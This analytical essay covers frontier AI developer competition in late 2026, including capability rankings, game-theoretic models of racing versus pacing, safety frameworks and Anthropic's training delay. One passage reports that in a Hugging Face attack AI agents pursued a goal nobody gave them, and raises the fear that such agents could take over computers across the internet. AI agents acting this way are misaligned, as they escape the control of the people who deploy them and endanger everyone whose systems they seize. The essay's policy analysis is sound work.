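The leading AI developers had models of similar capability in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI also reported that Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

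Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that usually takes about four months. Eight days later OpenAI had roughly caught up. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed the two models together at the top of the index. These scores cover only released models, so a developer could have had a longer lead with unreleased models.

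It is also unclear which developer was leading, because the ranking changes with the task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in late November but judged it bad at software engineering. If software skill matters most for building the next generation of AI, the overall ranking could identify the wrong leader.

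A large gap would therefore have to be created, which by a rough calculation would take an enormous transfer of compute. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year. If that growth alone explained a year's progress, a developer would need three times its rival's compute to be one year ahead. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips and OpenAI 1.74 million. For Anthropic to have three times as much as OpenAI, OpenAI would have to transfer the equivalent of about 1 million chips to it, or 58% of OpenAI's total.

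Even then, Google DeepMind would have had its 1.58 million, and Anthropic would have led it by less than four months by the same calculation. That calculation also overstates the effect of compute, because part of each year's progress comes from better methods, which rivals can copy. When three strong developers are close together, taking resources from one of them mostly changes which one is in second place.

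A smaller shift could still have helped or hurt, but it would have been hard to predict which. Compute contracts run for years, while the lead passed from one developer to another within weeks. Chips that Anthropic ordered when it was ahead might arrive when it was behind, and would then help it catch up instead of extending its lead.

Three of the five frontier developers were near the top, but nobody knows whether three or five is too many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number of firms depends on the size of the prize, the harm from a catastrophe and how well safety spending works, and none of these has been measured well enough to settle the question. Support for Anthropic at least did not add a contender, since it was already one of the leaders. Money that turned another careful company into a sixth frontier developer would have added one.

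The evidence on safety spending and conduct doesn't establish a real difference in preferences large enough to satisfy Jensen and colleagues' condition, which requires rivals to think safety is almost trivially easy. OpenAI has paused training and paid for costly monitoring, so it doesn't seem to believe this. The condition might hold better for some other developers, in which case taking compute from them would do more good than taking it from OpenAI.

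### What the models leave out

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Jensen and colleagues, one developer's safety research never makes another's systems safer. Adding published safety methods that other developers could use would strengthen the case for a careful leader, but it would also bring back free-riding.

Both models also have a single winner and a single prize. Real developers earn money from each generation of AI systems, and a company that is second in November can be first in January, so they are probably less tempted to risk everything on one release. That temptation could grow again if AI systems became good enough at AI research for a short lead to widen by itself.

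Developers can also be too slow to enter a market, for selfish reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies choose to release AI whose safety is uncertain. A company may release too early to gain the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from a rival's accidents without risking its own. Early release becomes more likely when companies' technologies are more alike. Giving a careful developer the same kind of compute as its rivals, to train models in the same way, would not reduce that similarity.

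In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can't enter or leave the race, although driving a competitor out might be the most important effect of a very large shift. Developers also choose only once, both in this model and in Armstrong and colleagues'. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that developers in such a static race can't watch one another and respond. A leader can't, for example, slow down for a month, see whether its rivals do the same, and then decide what to do.

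## What would a cautious leader do with its lead, and how would rivals respond?

A developer that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on safety and still reach the next level of capability first. The lead doesn't make AI safer if the developer uses that time to pull further ahead instead.

The extra time also helps little unless researchers can learn something from it. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone. Researchers can learn far more from current models about what can go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

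### When a leader would choose to wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Each company's capability grows at the speed it picks. A safety line, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

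There is no danger while the more capable company is on or below the line. Once it is above the line, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk tends to grow the further above the line that company is. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because models above the line still exist.

Until a disaster happens, a company with capability a, whose rival has capability b, earns

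profit = e^(αa − βb)

where α is greater than β, so both companies profit when both advance. They care about nothing except profit.

The companies can either race forever or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the company behind races to catch up, while the leader may advance to a chosen distance above the safety line and then pause until either the line or its rival reaches it. Once the companies are level and on the line, both advance at the line's speed. If safety is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause at all.

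Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike during a race:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

If both companies slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. If the hazard is lower than that, both would rather race. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is between these two amounts, both companies would be better off slowing down together, but neither wants to slow down unless it expects the other to do so too.

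In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Company A is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1. Racing is worth 0.345 to A for each unit of its current profit. Pacing is worth 0.370 if B will also pace once it has caught up, but only 0.340 if B will keep racing. A's decision therefore depends on whether it expects B to pace after catching up.

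The size of the lead matters too. The next table uses the same formulas and assumes that B will pace once it catches up:

| A's lead | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

A is willing to wait only while its lead is below about 0.29. A larger lead earns more, so A loses more by letting B catch up. If A's supporters widen its lead past that point, A could race when it would otherwise have waited. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider lead made the leader safer because it could use up its advantage on safety and still win.

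This warning applies to a leader that cares only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if companies also count some of the harm to society, as safety-concerned developers do by definition. Above the upper limit, even a purely commercial leader on the safety line will wait, however large its lead.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Although g is fixed in the model, a careful developer that publishes its safety research would presumably raise g. This could change its rivals' behaviour even if the developer never took the lead.

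Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If a new model becomes visible only at release, a company could race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, companies can sustain pacing if the delay before a rival responds is at most about 0.6 units of time, in which a secret racer would gain a lead of 0.3. With a longer delay, a company does better by racing in secret. Outside evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the delay, so they may help even if they have no power to stop anything.

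Both companies in this model, A and B, have the same top speed, so the model can represent extra compute only as a larger starting lead. It therefore can't show what happens when A also becomes faster than B.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a case in which three equal developers pass through a "takeoff" period. The period starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a constant share of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. If all three put 50% of their compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a catastrophe occurs at any developer, all three lose everything.

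Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up. Each extra month of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%. But delay also prolongs the danger from AI models that already exist, so it would raise the risk if safety research produced no knowledge.

Gan then asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of disaster added up over the whole period. The smallest reduction that a racing developer will accept is

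N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r = 0.0025 is the monthly discount rate. The winner's prize is a fraction π = 0.5 of the industry's final value, and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start helps a developer win it. The result is 0.0825.

Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, a reduction of only 0.0025, or r, justifies another month. Part of the difference arises because a developer that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own systems, a third of the total, but most of it comes from the fear of losing the prize.

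The next table shows what happens when one developer cuts its research and the other two respond. The last column follows from Gan's formulas:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Its chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
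| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The best common rule in the model is a research share of 0.06%, under which the three developers would take 69 months instead of 18. A developer that follows this rule alone slows its rivals somewhat, but it achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk and almost certainly loses the prize.

The 27% figure understates the effect of restraint. When any of three developers can cause a catastrophe, removing the first source of danger lowers the overall probability less than removing the last. Measured by cumulative hazard, a single developer's restraint achieves about 41% of the reduction that the common rule does, which is more than that developer's one-third share of the industry. But a 57% chance of catastrophe would still be appallingly high.

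The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When a careful developer holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer will own anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's main case, it is exactly three times that amount. By the same formulas, if the prize is worth less than what each developer will own anyway, the rivals speed up even when the careful developer almost stops competing.

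Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Gan derived how fast safety research works from the same example's estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan assumed the safety share, the size of the prize and the growth of compute, and chose the value of κ that makes racing developers put 50% into research. The model therefore shows what would follow if developers raced at that speed, but doesn't explain why they would.

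The developers in Gan's model also start level and never change their research share, so none of them can slow down, watch the others and speed up again, as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Gan's figures describe restraint by one of three evenly matched developers, and a developer with a lead might give up less of its chance of winning by holding back.

### When every developer does more safety work

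Gan also raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. By the model's formulas, this would have cut the risk from 75% to about 46% if the developers had kept their research share at 50%. But safer systems make speed less dangerous, so the developers raise their research share to 75%, the most they can, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. The extra racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

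How rivals respond affects whether supporting a careful developer raises total safety effort, and how much that reduces the danger. In Warr's model, rivals do less safety work when another developer does more. In Gan's model, they go faster, so total safety effort could rise fivefold while much of the danger remained.

A leader could also give up its lead by publishing its capability findings. Gan finds that if every developer published all such findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the best common rule, because nobody could get ahead by doing more research and any research would speed up everyone's dangerous systems. This is the opposite of Anthropic's policy, which is to publish safety work and generally hold back capability work.

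But the result holds only if every developer publishes everything immediately. A single leader that published its methods would just help its rivals catch up. Gan also leaves out foreign companies, which could read the same papers.

### Evidence that players copy each other

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to choose the fast, unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect was weaker.

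Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, which earned them 1.4 more points in that round whatever the opponent did. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a setback could wipe out everything that player had earned. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The analysis of later rounds covers 2,888 decisions in 172 pairs.

The evidence for copying is weaker than the main analysis suggests. That analysis found an 80% rise in the odds of choosing Unsafe, but a second one, of the kind the researchers had planned in advance, found a rise of about 33% after rounds in which the player had chosen Safe. The second result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), as did the effect of being behind (p = 0.064). Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so these associations may not be causal.

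According to the regressions, players chose Unsafe less often when the maximum chance of a setback was 60% or 90% than when it was 10%, although one chart's caption gives the opposite direction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

They then built a simple model in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. So starting with Safe was best only when choosing Unsafe was very dangerous to the player who chose it, which agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a high hazard favours pacing.

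If developers copy the leader, they may adopt its visible precautions as well as its shortcuts.

Language models are a poor substitute for human players here. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game and found that they responded very differently to opponents and race position. Some could recite the rules correctly but still lost track of the score.

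### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for leading relies on rivals copying good practice, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company publishes its safety methods and also counts on pressure from recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic instead. Amodei says that the rivals then, "almost without fail", become interested in the practice that won the recruits over, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

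That testimony comes from an interested party and lacks details about which practices rivals adopted or how thoroughly. A practice that wins over job candidates also may not make a catastrophe less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters.

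A more serious objection, from Mowshowitz, is that a company racing to the frontier to set an example draws others into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the best practices on offer are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that is a bad trade. Amodei admits that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for giving a careful developer enough compute to lead, since it could set much of the same example from second place.

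Safety frameworks are probably the best example of copying. In these documents, developers list dangerous abilities, explain how they will test for them and commit to safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025.

This order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies to adopt frameworks. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and California later wrote a similar requirement into SB 53. Anthropic may have made it easier for governments to ask for frameworks by showing that they were practical. It is hard to tell how many companies would have written one without government pressure.

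A more recent case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's pilot came about two months after Anthropic's commitment, but a government had again acted in between. On 29 September, five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The practices that spread in these cases don't necessarily slow a developer down, though a framework or an evaluator costs it some money and reduces its privacy. The accord also calls for internal controls, a team to check them and oversight by an independent board committee, but it sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore concludes that the accord could lower risk through better safety work but wouldn't slow the race. Practices that would make a developer lose its lead will be the hardest to spread through a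 race to the top.

### Rules that loosen when rivals are careless

Safety frameworks can also allow one developer's weak safeguards to lead others to weaken theirs. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception.

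Such clauses are defensible because a careful developer protects few people, and loses customers, by withholding a dangerous ability that is already freely available. But they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's rules.

A threat to speed up can also help keep a race slow. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, two companies can sustain a slow pace if each knows that the other would race forever once it sped up. OpenAI's clause is a much milder threat of this kind. It could deter a rival that prefers a slow race to a fast one, but not one that wants to race anyway.

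Anthropic's abandoned promise to slow or stop alone was more demanding. The leader does roughly the same thing in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Amodei said Anthropic dropped the promise to gain flexibility, and the models also suggest why a company would want it. In Gan's example, a developer that holds back alone loses most of its chance of winning, and more than half of the danger remains.

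But rivals won't be convinced that a company will stay slow if it can drop its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down in response to a cautious firm, but this result applies only when the firm's commitment is credible. The later versions of these frameworks make such a commitment harder to believe, whatever the companies intend.

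### What Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to slow down that year, when it paused training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. It paused in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so it wasn't copying a careful leader. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

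In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

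The essay proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon expressed support for pacing.

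The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. Developers would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

Anthropic also announced steps it was taking alone. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it would try out a 14-day version of the waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. And it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

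Amodei said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the files someone would have to steal to copy it) and to improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

Of everything Anthropic announced, the delay comes closest to using a lead. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had roughly caught up with Anthropic's newest model by mid-November, so Anthropic may no longer have had a lead to use.

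The six-week delay looks smaller given how much Anthropic had sped up. The evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a year with six weeks of no work at all would have produced about 1.8 times the progress of a full year at the old speed. The delay covered only pretraining, so other work continued.

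Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), asked whether Anthropic's pause was just a normal gap between training runs, with the chips going to later stages of training. Embedded evaluators could settle that if they published how the company used its compute during the pause.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's price can move for many reasons. If investors tolerate a delay of this size, other developers have less reason to fear copying it.

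### How much time a leader can buy

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports waiting periods but expects Anthropic's own measures to have small effects. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's forecasting model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
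|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to an AI model. But they suggest that a short wait before every new AI model would push back dangerous capabilities more than a longer delay to one training run. Delaying pretraining may help mostly through what Anthropic does with the time, such as making its weights harder to steal.

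Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei has written of an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

By Amodei's own figures, a single leader that slowed down would probably lose its lead of a few months long before a year was over. If all American developers slowed down together, they could use their lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei hopes to preserve or lengthen that lead through export controls on chips.

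Moving compute from one American developer to another doesn't lengthen that lead. It could still help if it put a company in front that was more willing to slow down and to press for a law that slowed everyone. Amodei's essays are some evidence that Anthropic would do this. But the support from rival chief executives suggests that a national law might pass even if the most careful company isn't in front.

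Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

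Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries could be in the intermediate range where either racing or pacing can last. America's willingness to give up its lead would then depend on whether it expected China to slow down after catching up, and on whether each country could see what the other was building.
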